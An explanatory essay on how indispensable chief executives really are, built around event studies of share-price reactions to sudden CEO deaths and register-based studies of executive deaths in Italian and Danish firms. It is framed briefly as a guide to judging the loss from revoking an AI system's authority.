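# How indispensable chief executives are, and what this implies for revoking an AI

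## What it would mean for a chief executive to be indispensable

A company's board of directors appoints a chief executive to run it, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Boards often hesitate to dismiss a chief executive because they think the firm cannot do without that person. Since at least the 1980s, economists and management researchers have tried to find out how often this belief is right by studying firms whose chief executives died suddenly or went into hospital, and by following managers from one employer to the next.

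In the autumn of 2025, Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve a plan that could give the chief executive, Elon Musk, nearly $1 trillion in stock. "Without Elon, Tesla could lose significant value," the board's chair, Robyn Denholm, wrote to them on 27 October, in a letter attached to Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The same day, an interviewer on CNBC put the company's market value at more than $1.4 trillion and asked Denholm what it would be worth without Musk. She gave no figure. Asked whether it would be worth half, she said that was "very hard to tell", though there was "definitely a premium". Musk stayed, and Hu Shujuan (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Yicai that shareholders re-elected both of them to the board on 3 December 2026.

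Denholm described perceived indispensability, which is the loss that directors, investors or the public expect if the incumbent goes. Measured indispensability is the loss that a causal estimate attributes to the change. A board that confuses the two may keep a poor chief executive for years, or drop a good one too lightly. People who have given an AI system a position of authority face the same problem when they consider revocation, which means removing the system from its role or withdrawing some of its authority. They too have to ask what they would lose, given whatever would replace it.

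### The job, the people who hold it, and the next person in line

Someone who calls a chief executive indispensable may mean that the job matters, that some people do it far better than others, or that this person would be costly to replace. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

A chief executive is indispensable to the extent that the firm would do worse under the successor it could actually get. This depends on more than how important the job is or how much chief executives differ in skill. An airline captain's job is vital, but passengers lose nothing when the airline replaces one competent captain with another who is just as good. Even if captains differ greatly in skill, replacing an average captain with another average one does passengers no harm. They lose only when the departing captain is better than the replacement the airline can actually find.

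*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) describes a limiting case in which capable executives of every type are plentiful and firms can hire the one they prefer without cost or delay. Even if its chief executive died, a firm would quickly hire someone similar, and little would change. Leadership could matter enormously in such a world even though no individual leader would.

How indispensable a chief executive is depends a great deal on who the successor is. In *The Market for CEOs*, Cziraki and Jenter (2020) traced the background of every new chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1993 to 2012. Firms promoted 72 percent of them from within, and another 8.4 percent were the firm's former executives or its current or former directors. Of the remaining 19.6 percent, more than half had worked with at least one of the hiring firm's directors. Only 3.2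 percent of all the new chief executives came directly from the top job at another company, which was typically a quarter to a third the size of the hiring firm.

A chief executive's likely successor already works at the company, so the board should compare the incumbent with that person rather than with an imagined star from a rival. Promoting from within can increase the loss from a chief executive's departure, because there are few candidates, or reduce it, because the successor already knows the business.

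### The loss, written out

The loss to shareholders has three components:

loss = (firm value under the incumbent − firm value under the successor) + transition cost − pay saved

Both firm values are measured before subtracting the chief executive's pay, so that pay is counted only once. Transition cost is the one-off cost of changing leaders (search, delay, disruption), excluding any difference in quality between them. Pay saved is the incumbent's pay minus the successor's, so it is negative if the successor is paid more. Jenter and colleagues use the same components to explain why a share price changes when a chief executive dies.

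Suppose a firm would be worth $10 billion under its incumbent chief executive and $9.9 billion under the successor. The change costs $50 million, and the successor will accept $20 million less in pay over the appointment. The loss from replacing the incumbent is 100 + 50 − 20 = $130 million, or 1.3 percent of the firm's value under the incumbent. More than a third of that loss is transition cost, which doesn't depend on the incumbent's talent. A board can reduce this cost by preparing a successor in advance, and its chief executive will be harder to replace if it doesn't.

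The pay term is usually small at this scale. Cziraki and Jenter found that outsiders received on average $1.5 million more than internal promotions in their first full year, which is little for a firm worth billions. In principle, though, the pay term could offset the entire loss to shareholders. If the incumbent in the example cost $150 million more than the successor, the firm would do worse without the incumbent, but shareholders would lose nothing because the extra pay had absorbed the whole benefit. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen used sudden deaths to compare what executives add to a firm's value with what they take in pay.

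The loss can also be negative. Suppose a better successor would make the firm worth $10,200 million after the change. The loss is then −200 + 50 − 20 = −170, so shareholders gain $170 million from the departure. Because changing leaders costs money, the firm would, with these figures, have to be worth at least $30 million more under the successor for shareholders to avoid a loss.

In a labour market without frictions, no firm would gain from losing its chief executive, because the board would already have hired the better candidate. When a firm does gain, Jenter and colleagues argue, either it had the wrong chief executive or it was paying the right one more than that person added. They expect both to be more likely when chief executives are entrenched, meaning protected from dismissal in a way that serves them and not the shareholders. The confectionery company Tootsie Roll may be an example.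 *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016) reports that the firm's value immediately rose by 7 percent, or about $140 million, when its chairman and chief executive, Melvin Gordon, died unexpectedly in January 2015. The rise reflects what investors expected, and they may have expected something other than better management, such as a sale of the company.

### Why ordinary departures mislead

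Nobody can observe the same firm in the same years under both its chief executive and a replacement. The obvious substitute is to compare the firm's results before and after a change of chief executive.

The usual measure of a firm's performance is return on assets (ROA), a year's profit divided by the firm's assets. A firm with assets of $1,000 million and a profit of $80 million has an ROA of 8 percent. ROA varies from year to year, and its standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a single year's ROA from the average. If ROA follows a bell curve with an average of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, it falls between 4 and 12 percent in about two years out of three.

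A before-and-after comparison of ROA can mislead because much turnover is endogenous, meaning that the firm's own performance or prospects caused it. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates that bad performance causes between 38 and 55 percent of all departures. It treats the departure rate among the best-performing firms as the rate that would occur anyway, and attributes any excess at worse-performing firms to their worse performance. The official reasons for leaving are little help in identifying these departures, because even those that researchers usually classify as voluntary occur at a rate of 13.7 percent a year among the bottom twentieth of firms by performance, compared with 6.8 percent among the top twentieth.

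Boards also dismiss chief executives for bad luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Jenter and Kanaan examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that the probability of a forced departure doubles when the performance of the whole industry falls from the 90th percentile to the 10th.

This matters because luck does not last. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, set out the problem in a two-term model, in which performance in a given year is the manager's quality plus chance:

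performance = quality + luck

Luck averages zero, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next. Suppose a manager would earn an ROA of 8 percent in a year of average luck, but bad luck lowers it to 3 percent and the board dismisses the manager. If the successor is equally good, the expected ROA for the next year is 8 percent again. The change of manager appears to have added 5 points, but the same gain would have been expected without it. The tendency of extreme results to be followed by more average ones is called regression to the mean. In the extreme version, which Huson and colleagues call the scapegoat hypothesis, all managers are equally good, and boards dismiss the unlucky ones to keep the others working hard.

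The drift can also make a departed chief executive look better than they were. If one retires after a lucky year with an ROA of 13 percent, the firm's ROA will probably fall towards 8 percent whoever takes over, and people will then say that the old boss was irreplaceable.

Huson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of luck. They collected 1,344 successions at large US firms between 1971 and 1994, about 1,000 of which had enough data to follow performance afterwards. They measured the change in operating return on assets (operating income divided by assets) from one year before the succession to three years after. The average firm's return fell by 0.3 percentage points, but rose by 0.3 points relative to the median firm in its industry. They also compared each firm with others, nearly always in the same industry, whose return in the year before the succession had been within 10 percent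 of its own. Those firms had presumably had similar luck, which would fade in the same way. Relative to them, the average firm's return rose by 0.9 points.

The same successions look slightly harmful or moderately helpful depending on the comparison. For the 16 percent that were forced, the average gain was 1.1 points before matching and 1.3 points relative to matched firms, though the median matched change was indistinguishable from zero. Huson and colleagues concluded that new managers were on the whole better than the old ones, and that dismissed managers were not mere scapegoats. The averages point that way, but the firms were matched on results, and two firms may have the same poor result because one had bad luck and the other had bad management.

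Matching also doesn't solve a more basic problem, which is that boards mostly dismiss managers they think they can do without. Even a perfect estimate of what follows a dismissal would therefore provide little evidence about the chief executives whom boards are afraid to dismiss, who are the ones the argument is about.

Tougher competition may push a firm both to replace its chief executive and to cut costs, in which case profits recover for reasons that have little to do with the successor. *Product market competition shocks firm performance and CEO turnover* warns against inferring causation from that sequence. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found unusually large changes in company policy after departures caused by the firm's situation, but not after other departures. Part of what looks like a new leader's influence may therefore come from the board's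 decision to change course and choose a successor who would carry it out.

Comparing different firms, instead of one firm over time, introduces a different error. Better firms are likely to attract better chief executives, as Jenter and colleagues note, so a strong firm with an admired leader is weak evidence that the leader made it strong. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) adds a term to the model for characteristics of the firm that stay when the chief executive leaves, so profit is the sum of those characteristics, the chief executive's quality and chance. An ROA of 12 percent might consist of 9 points from the firm's products and markets, 2 from a lucky year and 1 from the manager. If the successor contributed nothing, ROA would fall by 1 point.

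Outsiders see only the total of 12. Fisman and colleagues point to people's well-known tendency to credit or blame the person involved in an outcome and overlook the circumstances. In their model, the board can distinguish the parts of the total, while shareholders may attribute the luck to the chief executive. It is doubtful how well real boards can separate luck from the rest if they dismiss chief executives for downturns in the industry.

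### Four ways round the problem

Researchers have used four methods to study how much chief executives matter. Some study sudden deaths, which remove a chief executive at a moment the board did not choose. Others study hospital stays, which remove one temporarily, usually with the same person returning afterward. A third method follows managers who change firms to estimate manager fixed effects, the parts of a person's results or policies that stay constant across employers. The fourth, variance decomposition, splits differences in firm performance into shares associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. The chief executive's share is called the CEO effect.

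The two statistical methods need to be checked against chance, because a model with a separate term for every manager will fit patterns even in noise. A placebo test does this by running the same analysis on shuffled or random data. *Revisiting managerial "style"* reports a placebo test of manager fixed effects in which randomly reassigned managers gave results about as strong as the real ones.

| Method | Part of the formula it captures | What it misses |
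|---|---|---|
| Sudden deaths | The whole loss, as investors expect it when the share price moves | The size of each term on its own; the lower transition cost of a planned handover |
| Hospital stays | The cost of the incumbent's absence, which resembles the disruption in transition cost | Firm value under a permanent successor; pay saved |
| Managers who change firms | The part of the value difference that a manager carries from one employer to the next | The fit between a manager and one particular firm; transition cost; pay saved |
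| Variance decomposition | How widely results differ between the people who hold the job | Whether a given incumbent is better than the available successor; transition cost; pay saved |

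## How share prices react when a chief executive dies suddenly

When a chief executive dies suddenly, investors must decide within hours what the company is worth under somebody else, and the share price reflects their judgement. Economists measure this reaction with an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return that the market's movement would predict. MacKinlay (1997) explains in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* that a few days of prices can be enough because, if investors are rational, prices immediately reflect an event's effect on the firm's value. Economists therefore don't have to wait years to see the effect on profits.

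### From a death to an abnormal return

McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out the standard procedure. A researcher first finds the day on which news of each death reached the market. Then, for each firm, the researcher takes daily returns from an earlier period (say, from 250 to 50 days before the death) and estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

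expected return = a + b × market return

The constant a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. On the day a company announces its chief executive's death, the market falls by 1 percent and the company's share by 4 percent. The expected return is −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −2.8 percent. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days, because the news may leak before the announcement and investors may need time to react, and then averages the totals across firms.

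The exact formula hardly matters over so short a period. Jenter and colleagues subtracted the return on the whole US market from each share's return, and got similar results when they fitted the formula above. The method depends more on three assumptions that McWilliams and Siegel list: prices reflect news quickly, the event surprised investors, and nothing else important happened to the firm in those days.

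Sudden deaths surprise investors more reliably than dismissals or retirements do, and the board does not choose when they happen. Jenter and colleagues counted a death as sudden only if they found no earlier sign of poor health. Of the 152 deaths they counted, half were heart attacks and a quarter were accidents. They left out ten suicides, which a firm's troubles might have helped to cause. They also checked whether the strain of a failing business might have caused the other deaths, and found that the firms' shares had not done badly in the two years before those deaths.

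Sudden deaths therefore remove chief executives almost at random with respect to the firm's prospects. But the firms are not typical of the companies people usually argue about. Among the firms that suffered a sudden death, half had assets of less than about $82 million, and founders ran 39 percent. A company the size of Tesla is far outside the range of this sample.

The abnormal return measures the loss that shareholders expect, given the likely successor. The death causes the change in price, so the estimate is causal, but it is an estimate of what investors believe. Investors have a reason to be careful because their money is at stake.

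The share price before the death already reflected the prospect that the chief executive would leave some day. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen estimated from typical turnover rates that the chief executives in their sample would have stayed another 5.2 years on average. The reaction to a death therefore reflects roughly the next five years of that person's work. It should be close to zero for someone about to retire, however much he or she had contributed in the past.

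Investors may also know of a capable deputy. If so, a small price reaction may reflect the board's preparation more than the chief executive's mediocrity, though this doesn't invalidate the measurement. Nguyen and Nielsen searched company filings and news for succession plans, and found that deaths were less disruptive at firms with a plan.

### Small on average, large in many cases

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 sudden deaths of senior executives. On average, the deaths had little effect on returns between the death and the obituary. But returns varied more than usual from firm to firm, so investors were evidently responding to individual deaths. Share prices rose by about 3.5 percent after the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms, and fell by about 1.2 percent after the deaths of other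 chief executives.

Only 33 of the 53 were chief executives, and most later studies had between 24 and 81. Many researchers enlarged their samples by adding chairmen, presidents and other executives, which probably diluted any effect specific to chief executives. McWilliams and Siegel warned that one extreme firm can determine the average in a small sample. They reviewed 29 event studies in three management journals and found that only four had tested for such outliers.

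Jenter and colleagues (May 2026 version) use a much larger sample. They searched news reports and company filings for chief executives of publicly traded US firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012, and found 449. Of these deaths, 152 were sudden and 297 followed some sign of illness. They had share prices for 145 of the sudden deaths.

From the day before the announcement to two days after it, the average abnormal return was −1.02 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The returns had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so even with 145 deaths the average is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, a range from a 2.7 percent loss to a 0.6 percent gain. Johnson and colleagues studied 53 deaths. With the same spread, their margin of error would have been about 2.7 points, so they could easily have missed an average loss of 2 percent. Their finding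 of little systematic effect should therefore not carry much weight.

On the day of the announcement, the average share fell by a statistically significant 1.7 percent relative to the market. Over the next three trading days it gained 1.9 percent. Etebari, Horrigan and Landwehr (1987), in *To Be or Not To Be*, had already noticed that the negative response to a chief executive's death seemed to last only one day. Nguyen and Nielsen found that returns turned positive on the second and third days after the death, when firms tend to name an interim or permanent replacement. Part of the first day's fall may be due to alarm that the job is vacant, which fades when someone fills it, but the rebound is too noisy to be sure.

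Returns varied widely around the average. In a tenth of cases the share lost at least 13 percent over the four days, and in another tenth it gained at least 11 percent. Because share prices move anyway, Jenter and colleagues compared these returns with the same firms' returns over an ordinary four-day window that ended seven trading days before the announcement. In that window, the worst tenth of firms lost at least 6.1 percent and the best tenth gained at least 6.4 percent. The average size of the movement, regardless of direction, was 4.0 percent in the ordinary window and 7.6 percent around the death. The difference of about 3.6 percentage points is far more than chance would produce.

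Even this probably understates their effect. As Jenter and colleagues point out, a firm whose chief executive has just died tends to postpone its other announcements, so there is less ordinary news than usual. The subtraction is also conservative for an arithmetical reason. When two independent influences act on a price they sometimes offset each other, and it is their variances (squared standard deviations) that add up. On the announcement day the standard deviation of returns was 7.85 percent, compared with 3.86 percent three trading days earlier. If ordinary noise continued at its earlier level and had nothing to do with the death, the standard deviation attributable to the death was

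√(7.85² − 3.86²) ≈ 6.8 percent

Using a different method, Nguyen and Nielsen estimated that the standard deviation of skill among executives is worth 5.6 percent of firm value. They regard this as an upper limit, because their calculation attributes all the variation in returns around a death to skill. The 6.8 percent figure warrants the same caution, because it includes investors' uncertainty about who will take over and how badly the handover will go.

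### Other news on the same day

An earnings report or takeover bid within a few days of the death would also move the share price. Some early studies did little to rule this out. McWilliams and Siegel list a 1986 study of 127 executive deaths that used windows from as much as 90 days before the death to 30 days after it, with no check for other events. A firm will almost certainly have made some other announcement in a window of four months.

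Nguyen and Nielsen were stricter, excluding every death within a day of important corporate news such as quarterly results, a merger, a major strike or a patent. They also dropped cases in which one accident killed several executives of the same company, and one in which a plane crash killed the presidents of two companies that were about to merge. That left 149 executives who died between 1991 and 2008, of whom 81 were chief executives. Over three days the average abnormal return was −1.22 percent, again not distinguishable from zero, and returns varied widely between firms. The two samples must share many deaths, so the result adds little independent evidence, but it does make other news an unlikely explanation for the general pattern. Still, nobody can be certain that a particular firm's 13 percent fall was due to the death alone.

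### Whose deaths cost shareholders money

Jenter and colleagues sorted the sudden deaths by the characteristics of the chief executive and the firm:

| Group | Average four-day abnormal return | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% | 78 |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% | 24 |
| Founders under 59 | −5.9% | 22 |
| Founders over 65 | +7.0% | 11 |
| Smallest third of firms, by assets | −6.7% | 46 |
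| Largest third of firms | +1.6% (not distinguishable from zero) | 45 |
| Firms listed within the previous six years | −4.0% | 53 |
| Firms listed for longer | +0.7% (not distinguishable from zero) | 92 |

The average share price reaction is −1.0 percent for both founders and non-founders, because the deaths of young and old founders push the founders' average in opposite directions. Johnson and colleagues' finding that prices rise when founders die may therefore reflect the age of the founders they studied as much as their status as founders.

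Some of these groups are tiny. There are only 11 old founders, so the data are consistent with an average gain of anywhere from roughly 1 to 13 percent. The difference between the oldest and youngest groups is much more certain, and remains at about 8 percentage points after Jenter and colleagues adjust for firm size, profitability and other characteristics.

The gain of 4 percent after old chief executives' deaths suggests that investors expected them to stay and thought the firm would suffer for it. If investors had expected a 70-year-old to retire soon, the death would have brought the change forward by only a year or two, and the price should hardly have moved. Jenter and colleagues attribute the gains to entrenchment, and the returns by length of tenure fit this explanation. When chief executives aged 62 or over died, the share price rose by 3.7 percent if they had held the job for at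 least 14 years, but the return was about zero if they had held it for less time.

Some share prices may also have risen because investors expected the company to be sold, for example where an old founder had blocked offers for years. But within three years, the third of firms with the most favourable reactions were no more likely to have been acquired than comparable firms. This weakens the explanation, though only 16 firms in the sudden-death sample were acquired in that time, so the test could miss a moderate difference.

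Small firms lose the most in percentage terms, perhaps because their chief executives make more of the decisions themselves and have fewer deputies who could take over. The dollar loss may be modest, since 6.7 percent of a firm worth $50 million is about $3 million. The largest third of firms had no detectable average loss. This counts against the idea that the head of a big company must be especially hard to replace, although "largest" here means large for this sample, and individual large firms may have lost heavily.

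A board would still not learn much about its own chief executive from all these characteristics, which together account for less than 35 percent of the variation in returns. The share price may rise when one founder dies and fall when another does, even if both were the same age and ran firms of the same size.

In *How much are differences in managerial ability worth?*, Hayes and Schaefer (1999) tried to measure ability more directly by comparing share price reactions when managers died suddenly and when they left for a similar job at another firm. They argued that the managers who left should be better on average, because another firm had wanted them, whereas sudden death is unrelated to talent. After adjusting for age and tenure, they found an average abnormal return of −1.51 percent when a manager left and +3.82 percent when one died. They took the gap of more than 5 percentage points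 as a measure of what differences in ability are worth.

The direction is plausible, but I would not rely much on the size of the gap. Hayes and Schaefer had only 28 sudden deaths of chief executives, and their gain of 3.82 percent is well above the averages in the larger samples. Departures for another job are also not random, since a manager may leave because the firm's prospects are poor. Investors then mark the share down because of what the resignation reveals about the firm, whatever they think of the manager.

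### Quality, disruption or pay

The price reaction combines quality, transition cost and pay, which Jenter and colleagues tried to separate.

The median firm took 15 days to announce a permanent successor. About a third did so within a week, and all of those chose an insider. Among firms that took longer, about 35 percent of the successors came from outside. Neither the speed of the appointment nor the successor's origin made a statistically significant difference to the price reaction, and adjusting for them left the contrasts by age and tenure essentially unchanged. If disruption were driving the reactions, firms that took a long time or had to look outside should have seen larger falls or smaller gains. The test is indirect, since investors had to react before most of these appointments. It also can't detect harm from disruption that all firms suffer, though such harm can't explain why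 so many prices rose.

Deaths after a known illness give the board time to prepare. For 80 of them, Jenter and colleagues could date both the first public news of the illness and the departure. The average abnormal return was −1.0 percent on news of the illness, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the chief executive resigned or died, it was +2.1 percent, which was statistically significant, as if investors were relieved. From the first news to the departure, the average return was +1.0 percent, also indistinguishable from zero. These periods lasted 196 days on average, long enough for plenty of other news to affect the share price, and the illness itself may have harmed the firm, so these returns don't give a clean estimate of what advance warning is worth.

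Because pay can absorb some or all of what an executive adds, Nguyen and Nielsen set out to measure how that value is divided between executives and shareholders. Suppose that, over the years he or she would have stayed, an executive would create an amount S more than the replacement. Shareholders keep a fraction θ of it, and the executive takes the rest as extra pay. Then

share price reaction = −θS

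extra pay = (1 − θ)S

reaction ÷ extra pay = −θ ÷ (1 − θ)

Extra pay was estimated as the difference between what the executive earned and what firms of that size, industry and year typically paid, multiplied by the number of years the executive could expect to remain. Across the 149 executives studied, shareholders lost about 41 cents more at an executive's death for each additional dollar of extra pay. Setting −θ ÷ (1 − θ) equal to −0.41 gives θ = 0.29, so executives kept 71 cents of each extra dollar they created and shareholders got 29. The chief executives in the group kept 65 cents. On those figures, a chief executive whose death costs shareholders 1 percent of the firm's value had been adding nearly 3 percent before pay.

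Nguyen and Nielsen's estimate depends on the successor accepting typical pay. Jenter and colleagues checked what successors received after 48 of the sudden deaths. Median annual pay was $668,000 before the death and $667,000 after, though pay for the job rose by 21 percent at the average firm. If successors are usually paid about as much as their predecessors, Nguyen and Nielsen overstated the extra pay, and shareholders probably keep more than 29 cents. The change in pay averaged only 0.05 percent of the firm's market value a year.

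Savings on pay did not explain the large gains either. When Jenter and colleagues adjusted returns for ten years of the change in pay, the gains at the top of the range became larger. They conclude that investors were mainly reacting to an expected change in how well the chief executive suited the firm. That inference is reasonable but not firm, because usable pay data were available for only 48 deaths.

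Share prices rose after 63 of the 149 deaths in Nguyen and Nielsen's sample, or 42 percent. Nguyen and Nielsen read too much into individual prices when they infer that these executives had been receiving more than they contributed. Nearly half of the shares in Jenter and colleagues' sample beat the market by chance on the ordinary days just before the deaths. Some of the 63 executives were probably worth their pay and died in a week when the share happened to go up.

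### Whether investors were right

Investors may share the common belief that leaders matter, in which case a large fall in the share price shows only that the belief is widespread. Jenter and colleagues therefore checked what happened to the businesses themselves. They compared each firm with others of similar size, in the same industry where possible, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it.

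On average, sudden deaths had no detectable effect on operating performance, as Fee and colleagues had found in a smaller sample. Return on assets fell by 0.1 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, and the profit margin by 0.5 points. But these estimates are too imprecise for a board to infer that losing its chief executive would be harmless. The data are also compatible with an average fall of about 4 points in the profit margin, and the median firm's margin was only 7.5 percent.

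As with share prices, changes in profitability varied unusually widely. Return on assets rose or fell by 1.3 percentage points more than at the comparison firms, and the profit margin by 3.9 points more. These are considerable differences, given that the typical firm had earned a return on assets of 6 percent before the death.

The first share price reaction also helped to predict how firms would later perform. Jenter and colleagues divided the sudden deaths into thirds by that reaction. In the third with the worst reactions, return on assets later fell by 3.2 points and profit margins by 10.1 points, both relative to comparison firms. In the third with the best reactions, return on assets rose by 2.0 points and profit margins by 4.4. Investors' immediate reaction was a much better guide to later performance than the chief executive's age, tenure or founder status.

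Firms with the worst reactions also failed more often, meaning that they went bankrupt, were liquidated or lost their stock exchange listing. Over three years, their failure rate was 8.5 percentage points above that of comparison firms, while the rate for firms with the best reactions was 5.7 points below. The 14.2-point gap is based on only 12 failures among 138 firms and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

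Other news could produce the same pattern. If a firm reported poor sales in the week its chief executive died, its share price would fall and its later profits would disappoint even if the death caused neither. Nguyen and Nielsen's stricter sample makes such coincidences an unlikely explanation for the price reactions in general, but Nguyen and Nielsen did not test whether those reactions predicted later profits.

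Even without that complication, the prediction shows that investors can tell which deaths will hurt more than others, but they may still exaggerate how much all of them matter. The evidence on this is mixed. At the firms with the worst reactions, the later fall of 3.2 points was more than half of the typical firm's return on assets. A lasting loss that large would justify a larger drop in share price than most of these firms suffered, so there is no sign of exaggeration there, though the estimate is rough and the fall may not have lasted. At small firms, by contrast, shares fell by almost 7 percent, yet two years later Jenter and colleagues found no corresponding decline in operating performance. The damage may take longer to appear, or investors may have expected damage that never came.

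Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs*, studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives at US public firms between 1950 and 2009. They too measured only the size of each share price reaction, not its direction, and found that reactions grew markedly over the six decades. According to Gilroy, the increase came to about $65 million for the average firm in the sample, or 5 percent of its value of $1.3 billion in 2009 dollars.

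Crossland thinks the most likely explanation is that chief executives have become more important to performance, and he suggests that a faster-changing business environment has given them more room to act. But investors can share the same mistaken belief, especially if they all read the same admiring profiles. Share prices would show the same trend if chief executives were no more important than in 1950 but investors had come to think they were. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether deaths in recent decades also affected later profits more than deaths in the 1950s did, and Jenter and colleagues' profit data begin only with deaths in 1980.

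## Executive deaths in private firms and startups

Most companies have no share price, so economists can't measure how investors react when an executive dies. Instead, they use government registers and company accounts to work out who ran each firm, who died and what the firm earned afterwards. The results take years to come in, but they show what a firm actually lost, not just what investors expected it to lose. The registers also cover enough small firms to compare places where a successor is easy to find with places where good candidates are scarce.

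The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in performance at firms where someone died and subtract the change over the same years at similar firms where nobody did. Suppose ROA falls from 6 to 4 percent in the first group and from 6 to 5.5 percent in the second. The estimated effect of a death is then

(4 − 6) − (5.5 − 6) = −1.5 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a recession. Comparing each firm's later results with its own earlier ones also removes lasting differences between firms, such as a good location.

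The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed equally had nobody died. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups were already drifting apart before the death. If they were, a failing business may have damaged the executive's health, or an illness may already have been harming the firm. The four teams whose studies of deaths are described below all checked for such a drift, and none found one. This is reassuring, though the check could miss a decline that began only months before the death.

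### Italian firms with few executives nearby

*Are Executives in Short Supply?* (Sauvagnat and Schivardi, 2023) used social security records for all private-sector employees in Italy from 2005 to 2015. The records identify executives because they have their own type of employment contract in Italy. Executives make up about 1 percent of the workforce and include people who run only part of a firm, so the study covers more than chief executives. The median firm had 37 employees and one executive.

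The records contain 1,076 executives who died at 60 or younger. The records don't give the cause of death, so the age limit is meant to exclude most deaths from long illnesses. Excluding anyone who had ever claimed paid sick leave made little difference to the results.

Return on assets fell by about 0.8 percentage points on average in the year of the death and the three years after it. Since the average return was about 4 percent, these firms lost roughly a fifth of their normal profit. Sales fell while labour costs hardly changed. Sauvagnat and Schivardi estimate the average loss at €759,000 a year.

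Sauvagnat and Schivardi then asked whether the loss depended on how many other executives worked nearby in the same industry. Of the executives hired from other firms, 35 percent came from the same industry and commuting area, compared with less than 2 percent if they had moved at random. They therefore treated each combination of industry and commuting area as a separate labour market. In Prato, a centre of the Italian textile industry, a textile firm has many candidates nearby, while a chemicals firm has few.

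They split the firms into two equal groups according to whether their market had few executives (thin) or many (thick). In thin markets, ROA fell by 1.8 points after a death, nearly half of average ROA. In thick markets it fell by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a fall of up to about 0.9 points. The loss in thin markets was 2.1 points in the year of the death, stayed above 1.5 points for three more years, then shrank and had disappeared by the fifth year.

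The boundary between thin and thick is less sharp than these averages suggest. Sauvagnat and Schivardi also estimated a version in which the loss changes smoothly with the size of the market:

change in ROA = −3.36 + 0.464 × ln(number of executives in the market)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With four executives, the number in the median market, the formula gives a loss of 2.7 points. With 50 it gives 1.5 points, and the loss reaches zero only at about 1,400, although 99 percent of markets have 340 or fewer. The formula assumes that every doubling of the market helps equally, so its exact values deserve little trust. But it does suggest that most firms would lose something.

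The supply of replacements predicted how much an executive's death hurt the firm, while the executive's tenure, age, sex and pay did not. The main loss therefore seems not to have been the executive's knowledge of the firm, its customers and its staff, because losing that knowledge should have hurt firms in thick markets as well.

Sauvagnat and Schivardi also tested whether thin markets differ in some other way that makes any employee's death harder on a firm. The deaths of white-collar workers who were not executives had no significant effect on ROA in either kind of market. The results were similar in the north and the south of Italy, which differ greatly in wealth.

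### How a shortage of applicants makes the loss larger

Sauvagnat and Schivardi explain the pattern with a model of a firm searching for an executive. Applicants arrive at random, more often in a thick market than in a thin one, and each would add a certain amount to the firm's yearly profit. Filling an empty post costs nothing, but replacing a sitting executive costs a fixed sum, which covers severance pay and disruption.

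When an executive dies, the firm can hire the first applicant or leave the post empty while it waits for a better one. In a thin market, the next applicant may take a long time to arrive, so the firm settles for someone weaker than it would accept in a thick market.

Applications keep arriving after the post is filled. The firm replaces its new executive if someone appears who is enough of an improvement to justify the fixed cost. It stops looking once even the best possible applicant would not be worth the change, which happens when the executive's yearly contribution reaches

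b* = B − (r + δ)C

Here B is the yearly contribution of the best possible executive, C is the cost of replacing the present one, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit, and δ is the yearly probability that an executive dies. If B is €100,000, C is €200,000, and r and δ add up to 10 percent, the firm stops looking for a better executive once the present one contributes €80,000 a year.

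This formula does not include how often applicants arrive. In the model, firms in thin markets therefore end up with executives who are just as good as those elsewhere, but take longer to find them. When an executive dies, profits fall further at a firm in a thin market because its first replacement is worse. The firm is then more likely to replace that person too, and its profits gradually recover as it does so.

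The Italian records fit these predictions quite well. After a death, firms in thin and thick markets rebuilt their executive teams at about the same pace, so longer vacancies cannot explain the difference in profit. In thin markets, however, the new executives were less likely to have a degree and more likely to leave early. For a market with four executives, the estimates imply that the share of graduates among new hires fell by about 21 percentage points and the share leaving within three years rose by about 13. A degree is a crude measure of ability, but the early departures suggest that many of these appointments were poor matches. Executives' pay at other firms in thin markets also rose by 0.5 percent the following year, as one would expect if a firm that had lost an executive was trying to hire them.

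Advance notice should help, since a firm can begin its search before the executive leaves. When executives retired, return on assets in thin markets fell by about 0.5 percentage points for two years, compared with about 2 points after a death. Notice may not explain all of that difference, because people near retirement may contribute less than those who die in mid-career, and they can choose a convenient time to leave.

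The model leaves out internal candidates, but a capable deputy is in effect an applicant who is available on the first day, even when there are few outside candidates. About a third of new executives in the Italian data came from within the firm, and that share did not change significantly after a death.

### Danish chief executives and their families

In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon linked the accounts of all Danish limited liability companies to the civil register and found 1,015 chief executives who died between 1994 and 2002. After the deaths, the firms' operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to their industry, or about a fifth of their usual profitability.

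The gap had closed by the third year after the death, but the firms did not go on to outperform others, so they never earned back what they had lost. Bennedsen and colleagues could not separate sudden deaths from expected ones, and they think this led them to underestimate the effect.

Deaths of board members had no robust effect on profitability, so grief or general upheaval is unlikely to explain the fall after a chief executive's death. However, a chief executive's death presumably upsets staff more than a director's does.

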